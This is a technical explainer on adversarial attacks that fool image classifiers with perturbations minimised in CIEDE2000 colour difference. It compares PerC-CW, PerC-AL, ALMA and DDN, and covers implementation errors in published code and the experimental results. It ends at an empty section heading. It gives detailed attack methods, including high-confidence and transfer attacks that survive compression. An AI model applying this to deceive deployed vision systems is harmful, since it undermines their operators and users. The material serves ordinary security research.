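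The last obstacle is that CIEDE2000 is not convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which guarantees that a search that can no longer improve locally has found the lowest value. If a grey is made yellower without changing its lightness, the difference from the original is 10/1.225 = 8.16 at a b* of 10 and 20/1.45 = 13.79 at a b* of 20. Since the difference is 0 at the original grey, a convex function would give at most 6.90 at a b* of 10. The chroma weight grows as the altered colour moves away from grey, so each further step adds less to the difference than the one before.

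CIEDE2000 is not convex, whereas L2 gives the attack a simple bowl-shaped penalty. The difference is limited, because the classifier's logits are not convex either, so even an attack that uses plain L2 is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. A published C2 is therefore an upper limit on the smallest colour difference that would fool the classifier, and a better search might find a smaller value.

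### The usual repairs

Programmers deal with the square root by adding a small constant under it, or by setting the gradient to zero wherever the two pixels are identical. The constant has to be small because even 0.0001 gives every unaltered pixel a score of 0.01, so an unaltered 299-by-299 photograph would have a C2 of 2.99 instead of 0. This hardly affects larger scores, since a C2 of 57.1 would become 57.2, but it would distort comparisons between very small perturbations. It is safer to use the constant only for the gradient and to report scores from the exact formula.

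Formulas with two branches need another repair. The conversion to CIELAB uses a cube root for bright values and a straight line for dark ones, because the slope of a cube root is infinite at zero. PyTorch, the software library most attack code uses, computes both branches and then selects one, so an infinite slope in the discarded branch can still make the gradient undefined. Limiting the input to that branch so that it never reaches the point of infinite slope prevents this. *color space*, a PyTorch file on Hugging Face, does this in its conversions between sRGB and linear light.

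For greys, the code can skip the hue terms and set their gradient to zero, but it must keep the chroma term, because the change in chroma is what makes a tinted grey visible.

The main jump disappears if the code uses the original pixel's hue in the weights instead of the average of the two hues. Sharma and colleagues suggest this, although swapping the colours then changes the score. In their slides, they propose restoring the symmetry by averaging the results from both directions. The symmetry matters little in an attack, since the original image never changes, but the altered formula is no longer the CIEDE2000 standard. An attack could use the altered formula for the search and the standard one to score the finished image. The flip in the sign of the hue difference remains, and Sharma and colleagues suggest in the slides that removing it would probably mean changing the formula and refitting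 it to the data.

### Errors in the published code

Sharma and colleagues created their test data because CIEDE2000 is easy to implement incorrectly. Several of their own early programs were faulty even though they gave correct answers on all of CIE's published examples.

Zhao and colleagues, whose attacks were the first to use the formula, published code that included a differentiable version of CIEDE2000. Rony and colleagues later tested that version and their own against the data from Sharma and colleagues, and reported that errors in the PerC-AL code made both its values and its gradients wrong. They did not say what the errors were or how large they were.

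One circulating copy of the PerC-AL colour code has two faults that would fit this description. It subtracts 39° in the first cosine of the factor T, where Sharma and colleagues and *Description of DeltaE2000* (Jumabayeva, 2019) subtract 30°. This changes T by at most 0.027 and moves the score of test pair 25 from 1.2644 to 1.2726. The copy also drops both the chroma and hue terms whenever a* and b* are both exactly zero in either colour. Pairs 7 and 8 would then score 0 instead of 2.3669, and an attack could tint such a pixel without raising its score. In a photograph, this mainly affects pure black. The copy may differ from the version that Rony and colleagues tested, so these may not be the errors they found.

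The errors affect the numbers that Zhao and colleagues published in different ways:

- Every C2 value is in doubt, including those for the RGB attacks they compared with their own, assuming they scored all the images with the same code.
- The L2 and L-infinity norms, the success rates, and the results on compression and on other classifiers do not use the formula. They remain valid measurements of the images that the attacks produced.
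- Wrong gradients did shape the images from PerC-AL and from PerC-CW, their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, if both used this code. Corrected attacks would produce different images, with different norms and different success rates on other classifiers.

The errors probably do not affect all the attacks equally. An attack that minimises a faulty score will tend to find colours for which the score is too low, while an attack that minimises L2 should not favour them. Correcting the formula could therefore raise the C2 of the PerC attacks more than that of the others. A small error would not reverse the ranking, because the PerC attacks scored about half as much as the RGB attacks, but nobody has published the corrected values.

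Results from Rony and colleagues suggest that the errors may matter. They ran a Carlini-Wagner attack with their own CIEDE2000 code, and on ImageNet photographs its median colour difference was 1.39, against 3.42 for PerC-AL. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite order, with PerC-AL ahead of PerC-CW. Faulty gradients could explain the reversal, but so could differences in tuning or classifiers. The median of 3.42 cannot be compared with the average C2 of 26.62 that Zhao and colleagues report for untargeted PerC-AL, because the two groups used different classifiers and images, one reports medians and the other averages, and the scores may be on different scales.

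It is unclear whether Zhao and colleagues have corrected their repository. The March 2020 revision of their paper changed the results on other classifiers because the code normalised images differently, not because of the colour formula. Neither group's paper records a correction to the formula. Anyone who uses the repository should run the test data on it first.

### Checking an implementation

The test data consist of 34 pairs of CIELAB colours with the correct score for each, to four decimal places. Sharma and colleagues advise against ignoring even a discrepancy in the fourth place, since it may be a sign of an error that is much larger for other colours. The pairs also help to locate a fault:

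| Pairs | What they check |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Whether the chroma and hue differences keep their signs |
| 7–16 | Hue angles and their average, including greys and opposite hues |
| 17–20 | Large differences, which make errors easier to tell from rounding |
| 25–34 | CIE's original examples, which miss the faults that pairs 1–16 reveal |

Swapping the two colours in each pair should leave every score unchanged. The hues in pairs 10 and 14 are exactly 180° apart, where the formula jumps, so rounding alone can move a correct program's result across the jump. *Validation of CIEDE2000 color-difference formula implementation using test data* (Lima, 2025) is a notebook with a check of this kind for the Python package SkinOptics.

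The code used in an attack needs to pass all 34 pairs, but that is not enough. The pairs start from CIELAB coordinates, so they do not test the conversion from RGB, and mistakes there can go undetected, such as using values from 0 to 255 where the code expects 0 to 1. The three colour changes worked out earlier, which score 3.17, 0.48 and 7.72, test the whole calculation from RGB onwards.

The pairs also test only values, and a program can return the right score with the wrong gradient. The gradient can be tested by computing the score with one RGB value raised by a tiny amount, computing it again with that value lowered by the same amount, and dividing the difference between the scores by the total change. The result should match the software's gradient. This check needs double-precision arithmetic and should cover vivid blues, near-greys, black and white. Identical pixels need a separate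 check that the gradient is finite, because the true slope does not exist there. The C2 of a finished attack should be computed from the saved 8-bit image, ideally with a second program, because rounding blue by a single level on a mid-grey can change C2 by about 0.6.

A ready-made alternative is adv-lib, Rony's PyTorch library of adversarial attacks. Its catalogue page, Ecosyste.ms' *adv-lib*, lists a CIEDE2000 distance and implementations of PerC-AL and ALMA, the attack that Rony and colleagues introduced. The library is open source under a BSD licence, has had eight releases and was still receiving updates years after the paper appeared. It has one maintainer, who now works in a different field, T-cell engineering for cancer therapy. Rony and colleagues report testing their CIEDE2000 code against the standard data, but users should repeat the test on their installed version, since the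 library may change with new versions of PyTorch.

Colour, a Python library for colour science, is a less certain option. JoniSuominen, in *Differentiable Colour Difference Functions*, asked its developers for differentiable versions because the library then accepted only NumPy arrays, which carry no gradients. The developers replied that they were considering a common standard for array libraries, and Colour's source code now supports other kinds of array. It may therefore accept PyTorch data, but this does not show that the gradients are finite at greys and identical pixels. Colour can still serve as the second program for checking final scores.

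## How attacks minimise colour difference while fooling the classifier

An attack that only lowers the colour difference ends up back at the original image. An attack must also change the label, which usually means moving the pixels in a different direction. PerC-CW, PerC-AL and ALMA balance these two aims in different ways, but they all exploit the fact that, even within a single pixel, changing one colour channel can often shift the classifier's score as much as changing another, with a much smaller ΔE₀₀.

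### A trade between green and blue in one pixel

Suppose a classifier takes one vivid green pixel, (15, 240, 15), as input and responds equally to its green and blue values. The label changes once those two values have risen by 15 levels in total. The attacker can add all 15 levels to green, all 15 to blue, or split them between the two.

An attacker who minimises L2 splits them equally, 7.5 levels each. For an attacker who minimises colour difference, the price of each channel matters. Raising green alone by 15 levels scores 3.17 and raising blue alone by 15 scores 0.48, which is about 0.211 per level of green and 0.032 per level of blue. If the cost is proportional to the step and the channels combine like the sides of a right angle, then raising green by *g* and blue by *b* costs

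$$\Delta E_{00} \approx \sqrt{(0.211\,g)^2 + (0.032\,b)^2}.$$

With *g* + *b* fixed at 15, the colour difference is smallest when each channel's share of the shift is inversely proportional to the square of the colour difference it produces per unit. A unit change in green produces 6.6 times as much colour difference as a unit change in blue, so blue gets about 44 times as much of the shift.

| The attacker minimises | Green | Blue | L2 (levels) | L-infinity (levels) | Estimated ΔE₀₀ |
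|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | +7.5 | +7.5 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 1.60 |
| Colour difference | +0.34 | +14.66 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 0.47 |

L2 rises by about 38% and L-infinity nearly doubles, while the colour difference falls to less than a third of its original value. A saved image stores only whole-number levels, so in practice the attacker would leave green unchanged and raise blue by 15.

This estimate leaves out the interaction between the green and blue channels. Extra green raises the pixel's chroma and extra blue lowers it, so the two changes partly cancel when an attack adds both. The effect is small here because most of the colour difference from extra green is in lightness, which blue barely changes.

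Both perturbations move the classifier's score by 15, so the larger RGB change gives the attacker no advantage against this classifier. It might help against another one, depending on how that classifier weights the channels. If green had twice the weight, the equal split would move the score by 22.5 and the mostly blue one by 15.3. If blue had twice the weight, the equal split would still move the score by 22.5, but the mostly blue one would move it by 29.7.

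How the perturbation is split between colour channels also depends on the classifier under attack. If the classifier responded 6.6 times as strongly to green as to blue, the two channels would contribute equally to the perturbation that fools it with the least colour difference. In a real network, these responses differ between pixels and change as the image changes, so an attack has to recompute them with a gradient at every step.

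### PerC-CW: colour difference as a penalty

PerC-CW keeps the machinery of the Carlini-Wagner attack and changes only the distance. The machinery starts from the problem that a label is useless to gradient descent, because it stays the same under most small changes and then flips. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the requirement that the image *x*′ get the target label *t* with a function of the logits *Z*:

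$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third label, *f* is 2. It falls to 0 when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and the confidence margin κ sets how far below 0 it can go. With κ at 0, *f* stops falling at the tie, but with κ at 20 the attack can keep lowering it until the target's logit leads by 20, which makes the target about 485 million times as probable under softmax as the next most probable label. For an untargeted attack, *f* is the correct label's logit minus the highest of the others, with the same lower limit of −κ.

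Carlini and Wagner chose this function after testing seven. The best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search was far too large near the adversarial example.

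Zhao and colleagues put the accumulated colour difference C2 where Carlini and Wagner had the squared L2 norm:

$$\text{minimise} \quad C_2(x, x') + \lambda\, f(x').$$

The weight λ sets the importance of changing the label relative to preserving the colour. Because C2 is not squared here, the shift in the one-pixel example jumps from 0 to 15 levels as λ crosses a threshold. Each level of shift adds about 0.032 to the colour difference, so if *f* falls by 1 per level, any λ below 0.032 leaves the pixel unchanged and any λ above it produces the full shift of 15. With a squared L2 penalty, a λ of 5 would give a shift of 5 levels, and the attack would succeed only once λ reached 15. The threshold is less sharp on a real classifier, whose logits are not linear.

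The attack must also keep every value between 0 and 1. It does this by searching over a new variable *w* and computing the image from it:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

The value of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so *x*′ is a valid image whatever *w* is. Carlini and Wagner preferred this to clipping inside the objective, where a value pushed past the limit has a gradient of zero and can get stuck. They also tried clipping the image itself after every step. On handwritten digits, with their best objective function, this gave perturbations nearly the same size as tanh did, so the change of variable makes the attack more convenient but not much stronger.

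The change of variable may even slow a colour attack. The tanh curve is flat near 0 and 1, so a step in *w* changes the pixel very little there. Zhao and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, which moves each entry of *w* by roughly 0.01 per step while its gradient keeps the same sign. Raising the blue channel of the vivid green from 15 to 30 takes about 38 steps, while raising it from 128 to 143 on a mid-grey takes about 12. Vivid colours usually have a channel near one end of the range, and they are also the colours an attack can change most for a given CIEDE2000 difference. A delay of a few dozen steps could matter in a round of 100 steps, though hardly in one of 1,000.

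### The search for the weight

No single λ suits every image. If λ is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the distance has little effect on the first steps, which push the image towards the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest λ for which the attack succeeds is usually a good choice. It gave a perturbation within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases.

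The attack finds this λ by binary search. It runs a round of gradient descent, then tries a smaller λ if the round succeeded or a larger one if it failed. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps in their tests, or 200,000 steps per image, although the Adam optimiser came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

The search must cover a wide range of weights. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best weights for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Classifiers trained to resist attacks often needed larger weights than ordinary ones.

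Zhao and colleagues ran PerC-CW with budgets from 3 rounds of 100 steps to 9 rounds of 1,000. Three rounds are too few to recover from a bad start, so they tried five starting weights from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one with the smallest average perturbation. For targeted attacks, this was 10 for PerC-CW and 1 for the original attack. For untargeted attacks, they used 100 for PerC-CW at the two smaller budgets and 10 at the largest. PerC-CW's weights are larger than the original attack's partly because C2 is in the tens while the squared L2 norm is around 1. Trying five starting weights raises the largest budget from 9,000 steps per image to 45,000.

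### DDN and the projection that colour lacks

The DDN attack (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper, avoids the weight altogether, and PerC-AL borrows most of its design. DDN stores a perturbation δ and a radius ε, which starts at 1. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy, scales it to a set length, and adds it to δ in the direction that helps the attack.
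2. It shrinks ε by 5% if the current image is already adversarial, and otherwise enlarges ε by 5%.
3. It rescales the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, so that the new image is *x* + ε δ/‖δ‖₂.
4. It clips the image to valid values and rounds it to 8 bits.

Scaling the gradient to a set length removes the problem that Carlini and Wagner found with cross-entropy, since tiny and huge gradients then produce steps of the same length. The radius changes by 5% a step because, starting from 1, it can then shrink in 100 steps to about the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, which is one level in one value. When the attack keeps crossing the boundary between labels, each pair of one enlargement and one reduction leaves the radius 0.25% smaller, so the radius continues to shrink.

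This made the attack much faster. Rony and colleagues tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one graphics card. The Carlini-Wagner attack, with 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps, took over 35 hours. DDN with 100 steps took under 10 minutes and found smaller perturbations on average, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. With 300 steps, DDN succeeded on all of them.

The rescaling in step 3 is a projection, which moves the perturbed image to the nearest point on the surface of a ball, the set of all images within a given distance of the original. For L2 this takes one division, because the ball is round and the nearest point on its surface lies on the straight line to the centre.

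A CIEDE2000 ball, the set of all images with a C2 below some limit, has no such formula for the nearest point. The shape of each pixel's part of the ball depends on the pixel's colour, because CIEDE2000's weights do. Around the vivid green it is long in blue and short in green, and around a grey it is short in blue too. The limit applies to all 89,401 pixels together, so the attack would also have to decide how much of the reduction each pixel should take. This means solving an optimisation problem with 268,203 unknowns at every step. The ball may also not be convex, in which case there may be more than one nearest point.

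An attacker could instead scale the whole perturbation down towards the original image until C2 reaches the limit. A few trials would find the right scale without extra passes through the classifier. However, rescaling preserves the proportions between the channels. In the one-pixel example, the classifier's gradient always points equally towards green and blue, so a version of DDN with this rescaling would always change both equally, even though changing blue adds less colour difference. A true projection onto the CIEDE2000 ball would remove mostly green. DDN avoids this problem with L2 because the gradient is already the direction with the greatest effect on the classifier for a given L2 norm.

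### PerC-AL: alternating between label and colour

PerC-AL replaces the projection with a second kind of gradient step. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows, with δ starting at zero:

1. Classify the current image.
2. If it is not yet adversarial, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, scale it to a length α<sub>l</sub>, and add it to δ in the direction that makes the target label more likely.
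3. If it is already adversarial, compute the gradient of C2, scale it to a length α<sub>c</sub>, and move δ in the direction that lowers C2.
4. Add δ to the original image, clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, and round it to 8 bits.
5. After the chosen number of steps, return the adversarial image with the smallest C2 out of all those produced along the way.

For an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy step makes the correct label less likely instead.

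In the one-pixel example, the classification steps raise green and blue equally until both have risen by about 7.5 levels and the label changes. The colour step then lowers green about 44 times as fast as blue, because the colour difference is about 44 times as steep in green there. The label changes back, and the next classification step again adds the same amount to both channels. Each pair of steps moves a little of the shift from green to blue. The movement stops at 0.34 levels of green and 14.66 of blue, where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the label changes with the smallest colour difference.

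A real image has no such guarantee, but the mechanism is the same. The attack repeatedly crosses the boundary between the labels, and each crossing is a chance to find an adversarial image with a smaller C2. The classifier may label the final image correctly, or that image may have a larger colour difference than an earlier one, so the attack has to store the adversarial image with the smallest C2 found so far.

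Cosine annealing shrinks both step lengths during the run, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. The classification step goes from 1 to 0.01, as in DDN, and the colour step from 0.5 to 0.05. For untargeted attacks, which need smaller changes, the colour step starts at 0.1 instead. These lengths are L2 norms on the 0-to-1 scale. In a 299-by-299 photograph, a step of length 1 changes the colour values by about half a level out of 255 in root-mean-square terms, and a step of 0.01 by about 0.005 of a level.

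The published algorithm rounds the image but not δ, so these tiny steps, each a fraction of a level, add up until they are large enough to change a pixel. They would be lost if the attack rounded δ too. Rounding the image at every iteration also means that the attack always tests an image that could be saved. Carlini and Wagner round only at the end, and if that spoils the attack, they repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time.

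In a targeted attack, the colour step is longer than the classification step for roughly the last sixth of the run, and five times as long by the end. A single colour step can then undo several classification steps. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this schedule or report results with others.

To enforce a confidence margin κ, PerC-AL changes the test in step 1 so that an image counts as adversarial only when the wrong label leads by κ. It has no weight to search for. A correctly classified original always gets a classification step first, so PerC-AL never needs the colour gradient at the unmodified image, where the gradient of CIEDE2000 is undefined.

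### ALMA: adjusting the weight during the run

ALMA returns to using a weight, but estimates it during the attack. In constrained optimisation, the right weight is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the smallest possible distance grows as the constraint becomes stricter. In the one-pixel example it is 0.032, the colour difference added by one more level of shift. Augmented Lagrangian methods start with a guess at the multiplier and correct it according to how far the current solution is from meeting the constraint.

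The textbook augmented Lagrangian method minimises almost to completion, corrects the multiplier, and then minimises again. The ALMA paper found this too slow for attacks that should finish in a few hundred steps. The method also needs a rule for when each minimisation is good enough. Rony and colleagues therefore update both the image and the multiplier at every step.

Their constraint is a ratio of logits. For an untargeted attack on an image with correct label *y*, it is

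$$d = \frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first label correct, *d* is 0.5. It is negative once the classifier mislabels the image. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the Carlini-Wagner function tenfold but leaves *d* at 0.5, so the same settings can work for classifiers whose logits have very different scales.

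ALMA then takes gradient steps on the distance plus a penalty *P* on *d*. The penalty depends on the multiplier μ and on a second parameter ρ that controls how steeply it rises:

$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1 - \rho d} & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope of this function at the current *d* is the new estimate of the multiplier. Both μ and ρ start at 1, so at a *d* of 0.5 the slope is 2.125 and the attack puts more weight on changing the label. At a *d* of −0.5, when the image is already safely mislabelled, the slope falls to 0.44 and the attack can put more weight on reducing the distance. Rony and colleagues tried another common penalty function, but its smaller slope raised the multiplier too slowly, which made ρ increase and led to larger perturbations.

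Updating the multiplier at every step makes it jump around. On one handwritten digit, with L2 as the distance, it spiked repeatedly, and the perturbation grew at each spike. Rony and colleagues therefore smooth it. With 1,000 steps, the new multiplier is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the new estimate, so in the example above it rises from 1 to 1.11 rather than 2.125. On that digit, smoothing cut the final L2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71. With 100 steps they use equal parts, because heavy smoothing would leave the multiplier too little time to adapt. They also keep the multiplier between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹² as a safeguard.

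Every 10 steps, ALMA checks whether to change the other parameter, ρ. It raises ρ by 20% only if it has not yet found any adversarial image and *d* has fallen by less than 5% since the last check.

ALMA bases its initial step size on the distance *d*, because L2 and CIEDE2000 have very different scales and a step size that suits one could be far too large for the other. It searches along the gradient of *d* at the original image for the step that would make the distance equal to a preset value, 0.05 for CIEDE2000 and 0.1 for L2. Rony and colleagues suggest setting this value to about a tenth of the expected final distance. The search measures the distance at trial points without using its slope. The step size stays constant until the attack finds its first adversarial image, then decays to a hundredth of its starting value. Like PerC-AL, ALMA returns the adversarial image with the smallest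 distance from the whole run.

### Cost, tuning and generality

Nearly all the computing time goes into forward passes through the classifier to get the logits and backward passes to get the gradient. Rony and colleagues counted these passes on ImageNet photographs. Their figures for a Carlini-Wagner attack come from their own CIEDE2000 version of it, which has the same design as PerC-CW.

| | PerC-CW | PerC-AL | ALMA |
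|---|---|---|---|
| How it balances label and colour | Fixed weight in each round, binary search between rounds | Switches according to the current label | Multiplier updated at every step |
| Forward / backward passes per image | About 5,600 / 5,600 | 201 / 100 or 2,001 / 1,000 | 100 / 100 or 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Main settings to choose | Starting weight, learning rate | Start and end of two step lengths | Distance covered by the first step, amount of smoothing |
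| Confidence margin | Part of the objective | Part of the test for success | None in the published version |

PerC-CW clearly takes the most computation. Its count is below 9,000 only because rounds can stop early, and that count excludes the search for a starting weight. PerC-AL makes two forward passes per step, while ALMA makes one. The extra pass seems to be an implementation detail, since the pass that gives the label could also supply the gradient.

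ALMA also needs the least tuning. Rony and colleagues set the first step once per distance and the smoothing once per budget, and kept every other setting the same across three datasets and ten classifiers. Choosing the first step requires some idea of how large the final distance will be. PerC-AL takes its settings from DDN, except for the colour step, which Zhao and colleagues changed between targeted and untargeted attacks. They tested PerC-AL on one classifier, so it is unclear how well its settings would work on a classifier trained to resist attacks.

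All three attacks can minimise other distances, because they need only a gradient, not a projection. DDN cannot, although other researchers later extended its approach to other Lp norms. Zhao and colleagues have used PerC-AL with a version of C2 that takes texture into account. ALMA has published results for the most distances: L1, L2, CIEDE2000, SSIM and LPIPS, which is computed from the internal activations of a neural network. Rony and colleagues have published the scripts, some of the classifiers and the 1,000 ImageNet images used in the ALMA experiments.

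ALMA has no confidence margin, which matters for colour attacks because Zhao and colleagues expect colour distance to help mainly at high confidence. The published ALMA requires only that *d* be negative, so it stops just past the boundary. A modified version could require a more negative *d*, but a margin in *d* is a fraction of the gap between logits, so it would not match a κ of 20 or 40. The high-confidence results for colour distance therefore come from PerC-CW and PerC-AL.

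## What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues compared PerC-CW and PerC-AL with attacks that limit RGB changes. Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with PerC-AL, on both ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist attacks. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, compared PerC-AL with their own attack, which hides its changes in fine detail. (This Luo is not the colour scientist who helped develop CIEDE2000.) The three groups used different classifiers and may have used different scales, so most of their numbers can only be compared within one paper.

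### Less colour difference, larger RGB changes

Zhao and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from a dataset introduced in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each photograph is 299 by 299 pixels and has one of the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet without any defence. Zhao and colleagues compared their attacks with the original Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN and I-FGSM, which changes every colour value by a small fixed step in each iteration.

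Every attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images. These are the average sizes for targeted attacks at the largest budgets:

| Attack | L2 (0-to-1 scale) | L-infinity (levels out of 255) | C2 | C2 as a difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-CW | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
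| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

Both PerC attacks reduced perceptual colour difference (C2) but made larger changes in RGB, as measured by L2 and L-infinity. PerC-AL's C2 was 49% lower than DDN's, while its L2 was 38% higher and its L-infinity more than twice as high. PerC-CW's C2 was 41% lower than the original Carlini-Wagner attack's, while its L2 was 33% higher and its L-infinity 84% higher.

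The number of steps affects how the perturbation is spread across the image. When PerC-AL went from 100 steps to 1,000, its L2 fell from 1.30 to 1.13 but its L-infinity rose from 11.98 to 17.04. The extra steps seem to have removed small changes in most places and enlarged a few. Whether anyone would see the enlarged changes depends on the colours they fall on. Raising blue by 17 levels gives a colour difference of about 0.5 on the vivid green patch and over 8 on a mid-grey.

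PerC-CW needs many steps to be worthwhile. With 3 rounds of 100 steps, its C2 was 150.44, only 6% lower than the original attack's 159.85, and its L2 was twice as high.

Untargeted attacks show the same pattern at smaller sizes, although these results are mistakenly labelled as targeted in the paper's caption. PerC-AL had a lower C2 than DDN (26.62 against 46.51) but a higher L2 (0.51 against 0.32). I-FGSM's average L-infinity was 1.02, so changing values by a single level was enough to fool Inception V3 on nearly every photograph.

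DDN's untargeted perturbations work out to a colour difference of about 0.16 per pixel, and PerC-AL's to about 0.09. Both are far below the customary threshold of 1, so a person would probably miss both unless the changes were concentrated in one place. A classifier this easy to fool is therefore a poor test of invisibility, and Zhao and colleagues expect colour distance to bring little benefit in this situation.

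### High-confidence attacks on other classifiers

Larger perturbations make a better test, and a higher confidence margin κ produces them. Zhao and colleagues repeated the untargeted attacks with margins of 20 and 40, then tested the resulting images on three other networks trained on ImageNet (GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152). They counted only the 767 images that all four networks had originally labelled correctly. The last three columns below show the percentage of these images that also fooled each of the other networks.

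| Attack | κ | C2 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20 | 375.74 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| I-FGSM | 40 | 576.06 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 20 | 159.00 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 241.92 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| DDN | 20 | 150.68 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| DDN | 40 | 238.37 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| PerC-CW | 20 | 90.86 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| PerC-CW | 40 | 136.22 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
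| PerC-AL | 20 | 75.43 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| PerC-AL | 40 | 115.17 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

PerC-AL's advantage over DDN in C2 grows with the margin. Its C2 was 43% lower than DDN's with no margin, 50% lower at a margin of 20 and 52% lower at 40. The absolute gap grew much more, from about 0.07 per pixel with no margin to about 0.41 at 40. At a margin of 40, DDN's average colour difference per pixel was about 0.80, so much of an image could be near the limit of visibility, while PerC-AL's was about 0.39. DDN also failed on 1.9% of the images at this margin. Its average excludes those images, which were probably among the hardest, so the real gap may be slightly larger.

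The gains in transferability are small when the attacks are compared at the same margin. At a margin of 40, PerC-AL fooled VGG-16 on 7.2% of the images (about 55), and DDN fooled it on 5.7% (about 44). The two were level against ResNet-152. A difference of 11 images could easily be due to chance if the attacks had been run on separate sets of photographs. Because they were run on the same set, a proper test needs the number of images on which each attack succeeded and the other failed, which the paper does not give. I-FGSM did better than every other attack at the same margin, fooling VGG-16 on 10.6% of the images, but its C2 was five times PerC-AL's.

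However, an attacker who cares about visibility would compare attacks that are equally visible, even if their margins differ. The hypothesis is that colour distance allows a stronger attack for the same visibility, and the table allows a rough test of this if C2 stands in for visibility. PerC-AL at a margin of 40 has a lower C2 than DDN at a margin of 20, and it fooled each of the other networks about twice as often. The result is similar for PerC-CW at 40 and the Carlini-Wagner attack at 20. PerC-AL at 40 also matched or beat I-FGSM at 20 on all three networks, with less than a third of the C2.

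This is the best evidence for the claim that the attacks get stronger, but it has two weaknesses. It relies on C2 to determine which images are equally visible. The success rates are also very low, since even the best colour attack changed VGG-16's label on only about 7% of the images. All of the attacks were designed to fool one network with as little change as possible, so they are poorly suited to fooling another.

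### Compression and rounding

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the high-confidence images still fooled Inception V3 after two simple defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds colour values to fewer levels. With 5 bits instead of 8, for example, neighbouring values are about 8 of the original levels apart, so rounding usually removes a change of one level but never completely removes a change of ten.

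Images made with a margin of 40 survived better than those made with a margin of 20. I-FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so its images survived best, but they also looked worst. PerC-CW did better than the original Carlini-Wagner attack in every test, and PerC-AL consistently did better than DDN. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains.

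The JPEG result is the more surprising of the two. JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, because people see less detail in colour, so it might be expected to remove the changes that a colour formula counts as small. The larger size of the PerC perturbations apparently made up for this. But Zhao and colleagues again compared attacks at the same margin, and they did not include an RGB attack scaled up to the same L2 as PerC-AL. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of choosing colours well from the effect of making a bigger change. This may not matter to an attacker, as long as the bigger change is harder to see.

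### Whether the changes are harder to see

Each attack in the comparison has the lowest score on the measure it minimises: I-FGSM on L-infinity, DDN on L2 and PerC-AL on C2. PerC-AL's low C2 therefore does not prove that its images are the least visible, any more than DDN's low L2 proves that DDN's are.

The C2 results show that an adversarial image with about half the colour difference exists for a typical photograph, and that a search of 1,000 steps can find it. This was not certain beforehand, because the classifier might have responded mainly to changes that people see easily. However, treating a lower C2 as proof of a less visible change would be circular, and the scores probably came from the colour code in which Rony and colleagues found errors.

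Zhao and colleagues also present example pictures as evidence. At a margin of 40, they judge the PerC images more acceptable than those from the other attacks, especially in smooth areas of saturated colour. In their opening example, the PerC-CW perturbation has larger L2 and L-infinity norms than the Carlini-Wagner one but is less obvious. These pictures are useful because they do not depend on the formula. But a few pictures cannot represent all 1,000, Zhao and colleagues knew which attack had made each one, and the result depends on the reader's screen. The paper includes no observer study, so its evidence on visibility is suggestive at best.

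The paper reports that neither RGB attacks nor PerC attacks do well in smooth regions with little colour, which fits the high scores that CIEDE2000 gives to small changes near grey. Attacks that hide changes in texture also struggle with smooth regions, because there is no texture to hide them in. Among smooth regions, a colour formula helps only with the vivid ones.

### Colour attacks on defended classifiers

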